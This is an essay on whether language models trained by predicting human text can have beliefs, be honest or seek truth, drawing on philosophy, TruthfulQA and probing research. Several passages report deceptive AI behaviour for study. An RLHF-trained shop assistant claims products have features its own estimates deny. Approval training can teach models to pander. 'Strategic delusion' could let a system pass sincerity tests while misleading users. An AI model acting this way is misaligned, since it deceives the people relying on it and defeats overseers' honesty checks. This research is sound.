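# Honesty and truth-seeking in AI models trained mainly by imitation

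## What honesty requires of a speaker, and why imitation raises a doubt

Honesty is usually defined as saying what one believes to be true. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their training by predicting text that people wrote. Many philosophers hold that belief by its nature aims at truth, and predicting text seems to aim at something else. Some researchers therefore doubt that language models have beliefs, and without beliefs a model could not be honest. The dispute is partly about what "belief" means and partly about how the models work, and experiments can test the second question.

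GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would sometimes state that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a case of a model imitating a common human misconception. If a person said it, we would wonder whether they believed it or were trying to fool us. The model may instead have continued the text as people tend to continue it, with no view about mirrors behind the words, in which case neither "lie" nor "mistake" would be the right description.

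### What each stage of training rewards

Developers train a modern language model in stages, starting with imitation training, also called pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of human text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that really came next would have had a higher probability. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual continuation, so confidently predicting a false sentence brings no extra penalty if the writer wrote that sentence. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, describes pretraining as the key stage in which models develop their core representations of knowledge, and often the stage that takes the most data and computation. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of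 examples or ratings. If the examples are sample answers written by people, the model is still rewarded for imitating text, though the text is better chosen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, prefer. Raters who look things up will reward true answers, but those who enjoy agreement will reward that instead, and training a chatbot on users' approval can teach it to pander to their opinions. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as the final number in a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. This reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of the answer, but it works only for questions that have a checkable answer.

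### Honesty, truthfulness and truth-seeking

Evans and colleagues relate three things: what a system states, what it believes, and what is true. With S standing for any statement, their definitions are:

- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

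A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. But a truthful system could still hold false beliefs that it never states, or state truths that it does not believe. A system that believes nothing and never speaks has all three properties, so Evans and colleagues add that developers should also aim for informative answers. In practice they treat truthfulness as a matter of degree, because anyone who makes many statements will sometimes be wrong, but they think complete honesty may be achievable.

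Honesty and truthfulness come apart in two of the four cases below, all of which concern the broken mirror.

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The system believes it** | Honest and truthful: it believes that no bad luck follows, and answers accordingly. | Honest but not truthful: it believes the superstition and repeats it. |
| **The system believes the opposite** | Truthful but not honest: it believes the superstition, but answers that no bad luck follows because raters preferred that answer. | Neither: it believes that no bad luck follows, and answers "seven years of bad luck". |

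Someone who knows about mirrors can tell from the answer alone whether it is true, but not whether the system believes it, because the superstitious system and the lying one produce the same words. *The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes incompetence, which is stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true, from dishonesty, which is stating something that it "believes" to be false. Researchers can sometimes tell which it is by studying the model's internal workings. Where they have no insight into what a model assesses as true, if it assesses anything, *The Singapore Consensus* calls honesty "operationally undefined". This is a claim about measurement, and it doesn't imply that models have no beliefs, since a model may have beliefs that nobody can detect.

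A talking system with no beliefs has no place in the table, and whether it counts as dishonest depends on the definition. By the formula of Evans and colleagues it is always dishonest, since it states S without believing S, but it is never dishonest if dishonesty means stating what one believes to be false. Neither result is much help in deciding whether to trust the system.

Evans and colleagues were unsure what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to GPT-3, so they proposed an approach that doesn't rely on beliefs. They define an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. In principle, one could test for this by changing the circumstances and checking whether the statements vary with the speaker's advantage and very little with the facts. They also recommend that public standards for AI require truthfulness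 first and honesty only as a supplement, since an inspector can check a statement against the world without settling what a machine believes.

Their other reason is a failure they call "strategic delusion". Honesty requires a system's statements to match its beliefs, and training can produce that match by changing either one. If a system is rewarded both for stating a convenient falsehood and for being honest, it can earn both rewards by believing the falsehood. A developer could even induce the belief on purpose, then deploy a system that passes every test of sincerity while misleading its users.

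This is a good case against relying on honesty alone, but a weaker one for doing without it, because applying a truthfulness standard requires someone who can tell whether a statement is true. Evans and colleagues expect that to get harder as systems improve, and compare the human evaluator, in the limit, to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. On such questions, we would want a capable system to report its best judgement plainly, which requires honesty.

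Honesty also requires a judgement worth reporting. Truth-seeking means forming and revising beliefs in response to evidence about the world, including evidence against what one was taught. The closest term in Evans and colleagues is "undeluded", but it describes a result, while truth-seeking is a way of reaching it. A system that had absorbed a flawless encyclopedia could be undeluded without ever having weighed evidence, and a careful inquirer can seek the truth and still be wrong because the evidence is misleading.

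### The claim that belief aims at truth

The slogan "beliefs aim at truth" comes from "Deciding to Believe", an essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams in *Problems of the Self* (1973). Williams meant three fairly modest things by it. First, we can assess a belief as true or false, which we cannot do with a habit. Second, to believe something is to believe that it is true. Third, a person who says "I believe that it is raining" is claiming, slightly guardedly, that it is raining, so adding "but it is not" sounds absurd. Williams used the idea to explain why nobody can believe something at will. Someone who knew they could acquire a belief whether or not it was true could not regard it as representing how things are.

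These points are too weak to pick out belief. The course notes *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) object that two of them hold equally for imagining and for supposing something for the sake of argument, neither of which aims at truth. Later writers looked for a feature that belief has and imagining lacks.

The philosopher J. David Velleman's answer starts from acceptance, his term for regarding something as true, which believing, assuming and imagining all share. He defines belief as accepting something with the aim of doing so only if it is true. The notes *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011) describe two ways in which this aim can be present. A person may intend to get the matter right, or a cognitive system that natural selection, education or training has designed for the purpose may serve the aim without any intention. Most beliefs, such as the belief that there is a chair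 in the room, form in this automatic way.

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, explain what a system must do to believe something rather than assume it. A belief tends to form in response to evidence for it, grow firmer with more evidence, and disappear in the face of evidence against it, while an assumption lasts as long as it is useful to the argument. They describe belief as "regulated for truth". The regulation can be loose, since wishful thinking does affect what people believe, and any mechanism that tracks the truth will do. They also hold that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. This standard explains why asking "should I believe this?" leads immediately to asking "is it true?", while asking "should I assume this?" does not.

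On this account, anyone who classes a state as a belief thereby applies the standard of correctness to it, so the harder question for a language model is whether anything in it regulates its states for truth. Shah and Velleman also remark that affirming something without regard to whether it is true is story-telling or conjecture rather than judging. Continuing a text in the most likely way seems closer to story-telling or conjecture in this sense.

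Williams had already considered a machine that produces statements. It prints out messages, marks off those it asserts from those it merely tries out in an argument, collects information through sensors, and arrives at some of its internal states from others by something like inference. Williams denied that such states are beliefs and called them "B-states". The trouble was that they led straight to the print-out. If the machine printed something that did not match its state, that would be a breakdown, and could not be an attempt to deceive anyone. Full belief, Williams thought, requires that the believer be able to keep quiet about it or to say something else. (Williams was quite happy to say that the machine *knows* when the aircraft leaves, and thought knowledge a more primitive thing than belief.)

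On this view, the capacity to believe brings with it the capacity to lie, and a machine that could not lie would not be honest in any interesting sense. It is far from obvious that current language models resemble Williams's machine, because a model can give a user the right answer to a question and then, when asked, a convincing wrong one, without malfunctioning. Still, the model may simply be producing the words of a different character, meaning another speaker of the kind found in its training text. If so, it may not be lying, just as an author who writes a liar's lines is not lying.

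Williams's last book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), returned to the subject through ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, the book defends sincerity and accuracy as virtues that any human society needs. These correspond closely to honesty and truth-seeking, and a doubt about whether a speaker has beliefs applies to both.

### The doubt as an argument

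With these pieces in place, the doubt runs as follows.

1. Honesty is saying what one believes, so a speaker without beliefs can be neither honest nor dishonest in the ordinary sense.
2. A state is a belief only if something regulates it for truth.
3. Imitation training regulates a model's states for likeness to human text.
4. Likeness to human text is not truth, and people write many false things.
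5. So a model that has had only imitation training has no beliefs, and nothing to be honest about.

The conclusion could hold even if nearly all the model's statements were true. It also applies only to the effects of imitation training, and the chatbots people use have had additional training.

The argument's weakest step is from what training rewards to what the trained model's states are like. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that keep track of their surroundings, because keeping track helped. A counterexample to Velleman, which *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* credits to a philosopher named Rosen, also casts doubt on whether origins matter at all. Imagine that a world and its inhabitants sprang into existence fifteen years ago. The inhabitants form beliefs automatically, as we do, yet nothing designed their minds to find the truth.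 A defender of Velleman can insist that these creatures have no beliefs, but that is hard to accept. If they do have beliefs, then we have to look at how a language model's states behave now to learn whether it has any, and its training history is at most a clue.

There are three main ways to resist the argument, and each makes a different kind of evidence relevant.

Some philosophers deny that belief must aim at truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Aim of Belief*, calls them "minimalist". For them, a state counts as a belief largely because of how it affects behaviour. Someone who believes that the bridge is safe, for example, is disposed to act in ways that would serve their desires if the bridge were safe. Drawing on empirical research, Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti argue in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief* that some human beliefs are a problem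 for the view that belief by nature aims at truth. The standard objection to minimalism is that assumptions and pretences also guide behaviour, so the account cannot tell them from beliefs. This objection is stronger for language models than for people, since a model can keep up a pretence for as long as it is prompted to. If belief is whatever best predicts what a system will do, then one can ask whether crediting a model with a belief helps to predict its answers, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) do in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

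Another reply is that predicting text already supplies the regulation for truth that belief needs. People write mostly about a world they share, so facts about that world help predict what they write. A program that predicts the next move in the record of a board game will do better if it keeps track of the board. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which introduces a test of whether models lie, acknowledges that attributing beliefs to models is debated. But it cites Othello-GPT, a model of the game Othello that maintains an internal representation of the board, and models in Meta's Llama 2 family that have structured representations of space and time. Since Shah and Velleman require only some mechanism that tracks the truth, and allow it to be imperfect, findings like these give this reply some support.

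It is less clear how much they count for. The comparison with natural selection is somewhat too favorable to the model, because an animal that is wrong about a predator may die, whereas imitation training rewards a model for reproducing a false sentence wherever people tend to write one. Another of Rosen's counterexamples also raises a doubt. A history teacher tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil then imagines only what is true, and truth alone regulates the imagining, yet the pupil's imagining is not believing. (One could answer that the pupil is only forming mental pictures, not regarding anything as true.) A model that represents the facts accurately in order to continue an accurate text might be in the pupil's position. To find out, we would want to know whether the same representation persists when the text calls for a falsehood, and whether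 it changes in response to new evidence.

Early results on how language models respond to new evidence were mixed. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how evidence affects models' confidence. Confidence and accuracy were high when the evidence was true and relevant. Both fell when the evidence was irrelevant, although irrelevant evidence shouldn't change a rational reasoner's confidence, and the models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Evidence regulated the models' confidence, but poorly, and models have improved a good deal since. The reply also depends on other findings: whether better prediction makes a model repeat human falsehoods more or less, how models do on experiments psychologists designed to study how children learn from observation, whether probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) find a trace of truth as distinct from what people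 commonly say, and whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Finally, one can accept the argument for a model fresh from imitation training but hold that later training supplies the missing aim. Velleman's account leaves room for this, since education or training can design the regulating system. Whether it does depends on what the later training rewards. RLHF rewards approval, which tracks truth only as well as the raters judge it. RLVR comes closer to rewarding truth, because a wrong answer fails the check however plausible it sounds, but a model could learn to get sums right and keep imitating everywhere else. Training that rewards honest reports might connect a model's statements to its internal states, or might produce the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues describe. The relevant tests are therefore whether training for honest reporting carries over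 to questions outside the training set, how reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes a model's handling of evidence, and whether any of the improvement extends to questions that no program, and perhaps no person, can check.

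## Human falsehoods in the training text: what predicting text rewards

The doubt about honesty rests partly on the premise that imitation training rewards likeness to human text, and the training loss makes that premise exact. For a given stretch of text, let p(w) be the share of human continuations that go on with w, and let q(w) be the probability the model gives to w. The model's average penalty is the cross-entropy:

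L(q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

We can split this into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

The first sum is the entropy of the human text, which measures how much people's continuations vary and doesn't depend on the model. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. (Since log x ≤ x − 1, Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which cannot exceed zero because each set of probabilities adds up to one.) The divergence equals zero only when q matches p everywhere. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human frequencies, whether or not what people wrote is true.

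Suppose that when people write about broken mirrors, 60% of continuations state the superstition and 40% deny it. The table gives the average loss for four possible predictions, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Probability on the superstition | Probability on the truth | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.85 |
| 1% | 99% | 2.77 |

The last figure is −0.6 ln 0.01 − 0.4 ln 0.99. Near-certainty of the truth gives the highest loss of the four predictions, but near-certainty of the superstition also gives a high loss. The loss is lowest when the model accurately predicts how often people repeat the superstition, much as a pollster does well by reporting that an electorate is split when it is.

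The frequencies also depend on context. If half the text about mirrors came from message boards, where 95% of continuations state the superstition, and half from reference works, where 25% do, the overall figure would still be 60%. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of source can achieve an average loss no lower than 0.67 nats, while one that can distinguish them can reach 0.38. Imitation training therefore rewards a model for learning which sources tend to be right.

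### TruthfulQA and what became of its scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) separates two causes of false answers. One is that the model has not learned something well enough from its training text, as when GPT-3 was asked for 1241 × 123 and gave 14812 (the answer is 152,643). A better predictor would make fewer such mistakes. The other is that the training text makes a false answer likely. The paper calls these answers "imitative falsehoods", and a better predictor should give more of them.

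TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat human falsehoods. It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. The researchers got 437 of these by trying candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarding those it consistently got right. They then wrote the other 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" passed, and they scored informativeness separately.

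The largest GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, had the best result, with 58% of its answers true. A person with internet access who answered 250 of the questions reached 94%. The gap was much wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% against 87%, so much of the model's score came from uninformative answers.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

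Lin and colleagues threw out the questions that the largest GPT-3 got right, which was bound to make that model look bad. But larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, which they had not used for filtering. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, the larger models did better. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. This is fairly good evidence that the content of the questions caused the failures, and that the models had learned the false answers from people.

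The trend did not continue indefinitely. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, cite work by Wei and colleagues (2022) in which truthfulness fell with size and then rose again beyond a certain scale. The cross-entropy argument can accommodate this, because what the loss rewards depends on the kind of document a question suggests. A question like "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" probably appears most often on pages that debunk the idea, and a better predictor may pick up on that. (This explanation is a guess, and a model could also have improved for other reasons.)

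Later training can raise the scores much faster. Joshi and colleagues took Alpaca, an early model with some training in following instructions, and fine-tuned it on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining 164 questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary question-answering data gave no improvement. Alpaca could not have learned the test answers from the training questions, because the facts in them had no bearing on the test questions. Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%, which suggests that the training mostly changed which of the things Alpaca had already learned appeared in its answers.

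"No" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model can raise its score by learning to answer "no" more often, without becoming more truthful in general. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised Alpaca's score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on falsehoods lowered it to 31%. At least for this model, general untruthfulness was easier to train than general truthfulness.

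A high TruthfulQA score from a current model would be weak evidence about imitation training, because developers add several further training stages, and because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may be in the training text. TruthfulQA is best read as evidence about models close to pure imitation, which made the same mistakes as people on questions that people often get wrong.

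### The charge of indifference to truth

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that a model trained on a loss with no term for truth is indifferent to truth. They take the term "bullshit" from an essay by Harry Frankfurt, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* presents alongside their article. For Frankfurt, a liar misrepresents the facts and his own beliefs about them, so he has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. A bullshitter pays no attention to the truth and misrepresents what he is up to. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people are what make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true.

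A machine without intentions cannot intend to misrepresent what it is doing. Fisher explains that Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires such an intention, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They count having no attitude to truth as indifference, so on their view everything a mindless speaker says is soft bullshit, even when it is true.

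Fisher objects that a mindless thing may not be a speaker. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", but nobody accuses it of saying something with no regard for the truth. Fisher offers a definition that doesn't require mental states, under which a system bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with content it has not first assessed for truth. By this definition, language models can bullshit but need not. In October 2023, Fisher prompted ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it produced several paragraphs describing the event and the photographers present. In November, it responded to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but two replies are weak evidence because the system's output is partly random.

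Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the charge more fully, arguing that it has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge turns instead to philosophical accounts of an artefact's function. This approach seems better, because a model's training objective can differ from the purpose people use it for. For example, a company may deploy a text predictor to inform people.

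Fisher's definition also turns the charge into something one can test. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compare the probability a model gives to a statement being true with whether it then claims that the statement is true. Their "Bullshit Index" is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the two. A model whose claims follow its estimates has r near 1 and an index near 0. A systematic liar has r near −1, and its index is also near 0, since a liar's claims depend on the truth as closely as an honest speaker's do. An index near 1 means that claims and estimates are unrelated, which is Frankfurt's case.

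Liang and colleagues simulated a shop in which an AI assistant could see a table of product features and the customer could see only prices. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 12% of the time before this training and 68% after. When the table left the feature blank, the rate rose from 21% to 85%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's own estimates changed much less than its claims, so it had mostly stopped reporting what it could still work out. Its ratings improved, with more than 80% of responses getting the top mark.

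Before RLHF, the model's claims were already related to the facts. It reported a missing feature as missing 62% of the time and a present one as present 88% of the time. This counts against the charge that imitation by itself produces indifference to the truth, though not decisively. The earlier models could already play a shop assistant, so they may have had some instruction training. The relevant facts were in the prompt, so the test measured whether the model reported what it had just read. And the "belief" used in the index is also a model output, the probability of the first piece of a multiple-choice answer.

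Hicks and colleagues are right that pure imitation training gives a model no preference for stating truths. But the charge of indifference conflates this with not keeping track of which statements are true. A model trained this way may still keep track, depending on how much doing so helps it predict text.

### Predicting can take more knowledge than writing

Predicting a text can take more knowledge or skill than writing it, so a model trained by imitation is not necessarily limited to what the people it imitates know. Consider a web page that lists cryptographic hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters, and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The page's author started with the text and computed the hash. A model reading from left to right gets the hash first, so it would have to reverse the function to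 predict the text. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper only had to record what their instruments showed, but a model would have to anticipate the outcome of the experiment to predict the numbers well.

So the loss keeps rewarding knowledge beyond what any author knew. It also rewards knowledge about errors, and predicting an error is different from making one. A chess teacher can predict a pupil's blunder without being a weak player. Similarly, GPT-3 could have given its answer about the mirror even if some part of the network represented the superstition as false.

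The argument correctly describes what the loss rewards, but training may not produce all of it. A secure hash function offers no partial progress to build on, so a model is more likely to learn only what hashes look like. A model also has limited capacity, and many easier improvements need it too. The bigger limitation for honesty is that the loss rewards a model for knowing the truth but not for stating it. Even a model that understood mirrors perfectly would minimize its loss by assigning 60% probability to "bad luck" wherever 60% of writers continue the text that way.

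### How truth becomes useful for prediction

A model could store many facts without marking any statement as true or false. Marking statements this way helps it predict text because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and authors who are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others.

Joshi and colleagues describe this in terms of "personas", groups of sources with features in common. News organisations such as the BBC and the *New York Times* share a formal style and agree on many facts. If a model infers that a passage comes from this kind of source, it can predict what the source will say about vaccines, even if that source never discusses them in the training text.

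Joshi and colleagues tested the idea with a small model trained from scratch on equations, each labelled with the speaker who had produced it. Every operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning. If the correct meaning was addition and the incorrect one subtraction, then combining 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. In one version of the data, some speakers used the correct meaning for nearly every operator, and others for almost none. In the other version, each speaker was right about a different scattered set of operators. The researchers then tested how the model completed an equation when a speaker used an operator for the first time. With the first version, the model predicted that a reliable speaker would be right again. With the second, it showed no such pattern, and predicted that even the most reliable of the new speakers would be wrong. Both versions contained correct answers for every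 operator, but they differed in whether being right about one operator meant a speaker was more likely to be right about another.

However, Joshi and colleagues picked the "correct" meaning of each operator at random, so nothing in the data made addition more correct than subtraction. The model learned which speakers agreed with one another, and it would have learned to group speakers who shared the same errors equally well.

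Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed the speakers and any differences of style. Their training examples contain two facts in a row, for instance the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has already memorised the facts can check the first answer and adjust its prediction of the second. When there are many possible answers, the saving on the second one approaches

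H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

Not knowing whether an example is true or false adds one bit to the prediction loss when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The smaller reduction in prediction error was still enough for a network to learn to separate true examples from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on data that was 99% true. Within the first 1,000 batches it had learned the facts, and it predicted the correct second answer even when the first was false. Its internal states didn't separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, it stopped predicting a correct answer after an incorrect one.

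The network combines two signals with opposite signs, one for the answer it learned in training and one for the answer in the text. If the answers match, the signals largely cancel and leave a short vector. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length, which amplifies whatever else a short vector contains, including the prediction of the next answer. If the answers do not match, the vector stays long and the rescaling weakens the prediction. The network therefore predicts the next answer more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

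The separation seems to require some false examples in the training data. It still appeared when 99.9% of the examples were true, but when all of them were true, the fully trained network never developed it, although a simplified version with fixed attention did. The human errors that raise doubts about a model's honesty may therefore also teach it to distinguish truth from error.

It is less certain that real text has the required clustering of false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues counted event mentions in 2,913 news articles. About 2% were labelled "certain false", and two such mentions fell in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks an event that the article presents as not having happened. An accurate report on a cancelled summit would contain several such mentions, so the count is weak evidence on whether false statements cluster.

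Their test on Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, is better evidence. They gave it simple factual sentences to complete, such as one about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct word was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the model's internal activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones tended to raise that probability again, which agrees with other experiments that detect truth from activations.

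The model may still track something other than truth. In the two-fact examples, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. The most common answer about the capital of France is also correct, but if 60% of writers state the superstition about the mirror, a model relying on this mechanism alone would treat the superstition as true. The mechanism that Joshi and colleagues propose could correct this, since sources that are right about capitals and chemistry also tend to deny superstitions. But neither mechanism helps when the reliable sources share a mistake. Doctors once widely blamed stomach ulcers on stress, and a model trained only on text from that period would see the claim alongside well-established medical facts. To recognize the error, it would have to notice that the claim fitted badly with other evidence, which is closer to truth-seeking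 than to learning whom to trust.

### The predictor, the author and the assistant

After false sentences, Llama-3-8B was more likely to predict another false one. This does not fit Frankfurt's description of bullshit very well, because he describes bullshit as indifferent to truth, and the model's predictions depended on whether the earlier sentences were true. A text predictor should continue false text with more of the same, so it is unclear who, if anyone, was being dishonest.

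A common way to think about this is the simulator view, in which a model infers what sort of person would have produced the text so far and simulates that person. The network is something like an actor playing a character. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trace this view partly to a 2022 essay by Janus. Fisher notes that Shanahan and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish the "dialogue agent", an application such as ChatGPT, from the "language model" underneath.

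The predictor only forecasts what people write. When it correctly gives a 60% probability to "seven years of bad luck" as the next words in a sentence about breaking a mirror, this is not a claim that breaking mirrors causes bad luck, so the ordinary notion of honesty barely applies.

An imitated author, like a character in a novel, can be sincere or lying regardless of how the network represents the facts. In the arithmetic experiment, Joshi and colleagues could recover both the correct and the incorrect answer from the model's activations just before it answered, whether or not the speaker was reliable. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that fit the speaker.

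Recent work treats the trained assistant that chatbot users talk to as one more character. Mahadik and Skapars describe the "persona selection model" of Marks and colleagues (2026), in which later training selects an assistant from the characters learned in pretraining and refines it. They also build on Lu and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in activation space that corresponds to how strongly a model is operating as its default assistant. If the persona selection model is right, it would help explain why a few hundred true answers changed Alpaca's behaviour on unrelated questions, since the training would only have had to change which character answered.

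Mahadik and Skapars compared the default assistant with honest and deceptive characters. They had a small Llama model answer the same questions in the role of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker, and the default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found that the direction along which the averages varied most separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. The default assistant lay near the honest group. A larger Llama model gave similar results. This is mildly encouraging, but it shows only that the assistant's answers resemble those of characters instructed to be open. Such an assistant could still repeat things that the network represents as false.

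Whether such an assistant is honest depends on whose beliefs count as the assistant's. If the assistant believes whatever suits its character, then a model playing a sincere but misinformed adviser is honest even when the network has the right information. A user who needs that information would want a stricter standard, under which the assistant's statements must match the network's best assessment of the truth, where it has one. Liang and colleagues' shop assistant told customers that a product had a feature when its own estimate suggested otherwise. This was dishonest by the strict standard, but honest by the lenient one if one could say that the assistant had become a salesman who believed in the product.

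## Children, language models and the blicket detector

A model that has learned which sources tend to be right knows whom to copy, but Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argue that copying even well-chosen sources is a different process from finding out what is true. Young children, whose learning they study, do both. Cultural transmission passes a skill or a claim from one person to another, and it succeeds when the copy is faithful. Perception, causal learning and theory-building use data about a changing world to infer what produced the data, and they succeed when the result fits the world, even if nobody has said it before.

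A culture needs discovery to produce new knowledge and transmission to save each generation from starting again. Yiu and colleagues see a language model as a powerful device for transmission, because its training rewards it for reproducing patterns in what people have already said. They argue that nothing in that training serves perception, causal inference or theory-building. If so, models should do well where the answer is already in the human record and badly where they have to work out a new causal structure. By contrast, Yiu and colleagues regard model-based reinforcement learning as closer to truth-seeking. In this approach, a system builds a model of its surroundings, acts on it, and corrects it when the results differ from its predictions.

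### How selectively children copy

Children often copy more than they need to. Horner and Whiten (2005) had an adult get a reward out of a puzzle box with a series of actions, some of which did nothing. When the box was transparent and the useless actions were easy to spot, chimpanzees skipped them, but three- and four-year-old children still copied them. Psychologists call this overimitation. It didn't help the children in this experiment, but it lets children pick up skills whose workings neither they nor their teachers understand.

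Young children are also quick to believe what people tell them. Jaswal and colleagues (2010) hid a sticker and had an adult tell three-year-olds that it was somewhere else. The children kept believing the adult on later trials, although each search had shown them that the claim was wrong. When the adult silently marked the wrong place with an arrow instead, other three-year-olds soon learned to look elsewhere.

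But children copy selectively. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-old infants an adult switching on a lamp by pressing it with the forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did if the adult had been clutching a blanket, presumably because they could see why the adult hadn't used their hands. By age four, children also prefer to learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly.

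The small network that Joshi and colleagues trained on equations also learned which speakers to follow, so this selectivity doesn't separate children from models. A more important difference is that a child can look under the cup. But the sticker experiment shows that a learner can have the evidence and still defer to a speaker, so access to the world isn't enough to make a learner seek the truth.

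### Choosing a tool

Yiu and colleagues tested their prediction with everyday objects. In one problem, the participant has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base, or a stove. Rulers are associated with compasses in people's experience and in text, but only the teapot is useful for drawing a circle. Children chose the functional object 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. GPT-4 chose it 75.9% of the time, and the weakest model 8.9%.

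Even in 2023, these results gave the prediction only modest support. GPT-4 scored about nine percentage points below the children and 67 above the weakest model. All the models had learned mainly by predicting text, so that kind of training can't explain why one of them nearly matched the children. A perfect score would not have shown truth-seeking either, because a model could have learned about the shapes of teapots from text. A test of whether a system can find something out has to use a fact that no text contains.

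### The blicket detector

Gopnik and Sobel introduced a test of this kind in 2000. A blicket detector is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The experimenter decides which objects are blickets, and their appearance doesn't reveal which they are. The experimenter also chooses whether any single blicket turns the machine on (a disjunctive rule) or a combination of blickets is needed (a conjunctive rule). A learner has to work out both which objects matter and which kind of rule applies. Psychologists call a belief about the kind of rule an "overhypothesis", and it is useful because the learner can apply it to the next machine.

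In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 four- and five-year-olds explore a virtual detector with three objects. On average, the children turned it on within 30 seconds, then kept experimenting for several more minutes. They were better than chance at telling blickets from other objects, but far from perfect. Among children who had first watched demonstrations of both rules, 71% produced enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others. Most children tried more combinations than an ideal tester, which would need about three and a half on average.

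Part of this inefficiency came from children testing possibilities that the researchers had not built into the machine. About two-thirds of them placed the same objects on it in different orders. Some repeated a test as if the machine might be unreliable, and about one in six tried it with nothing on it. These tests were uninformative only because order and chance played no part in how this machine worked. The exploration was partly prompted, since an experimenter had asked the children to figure out how the machine worked and then asked whether they wanted to try anything else.

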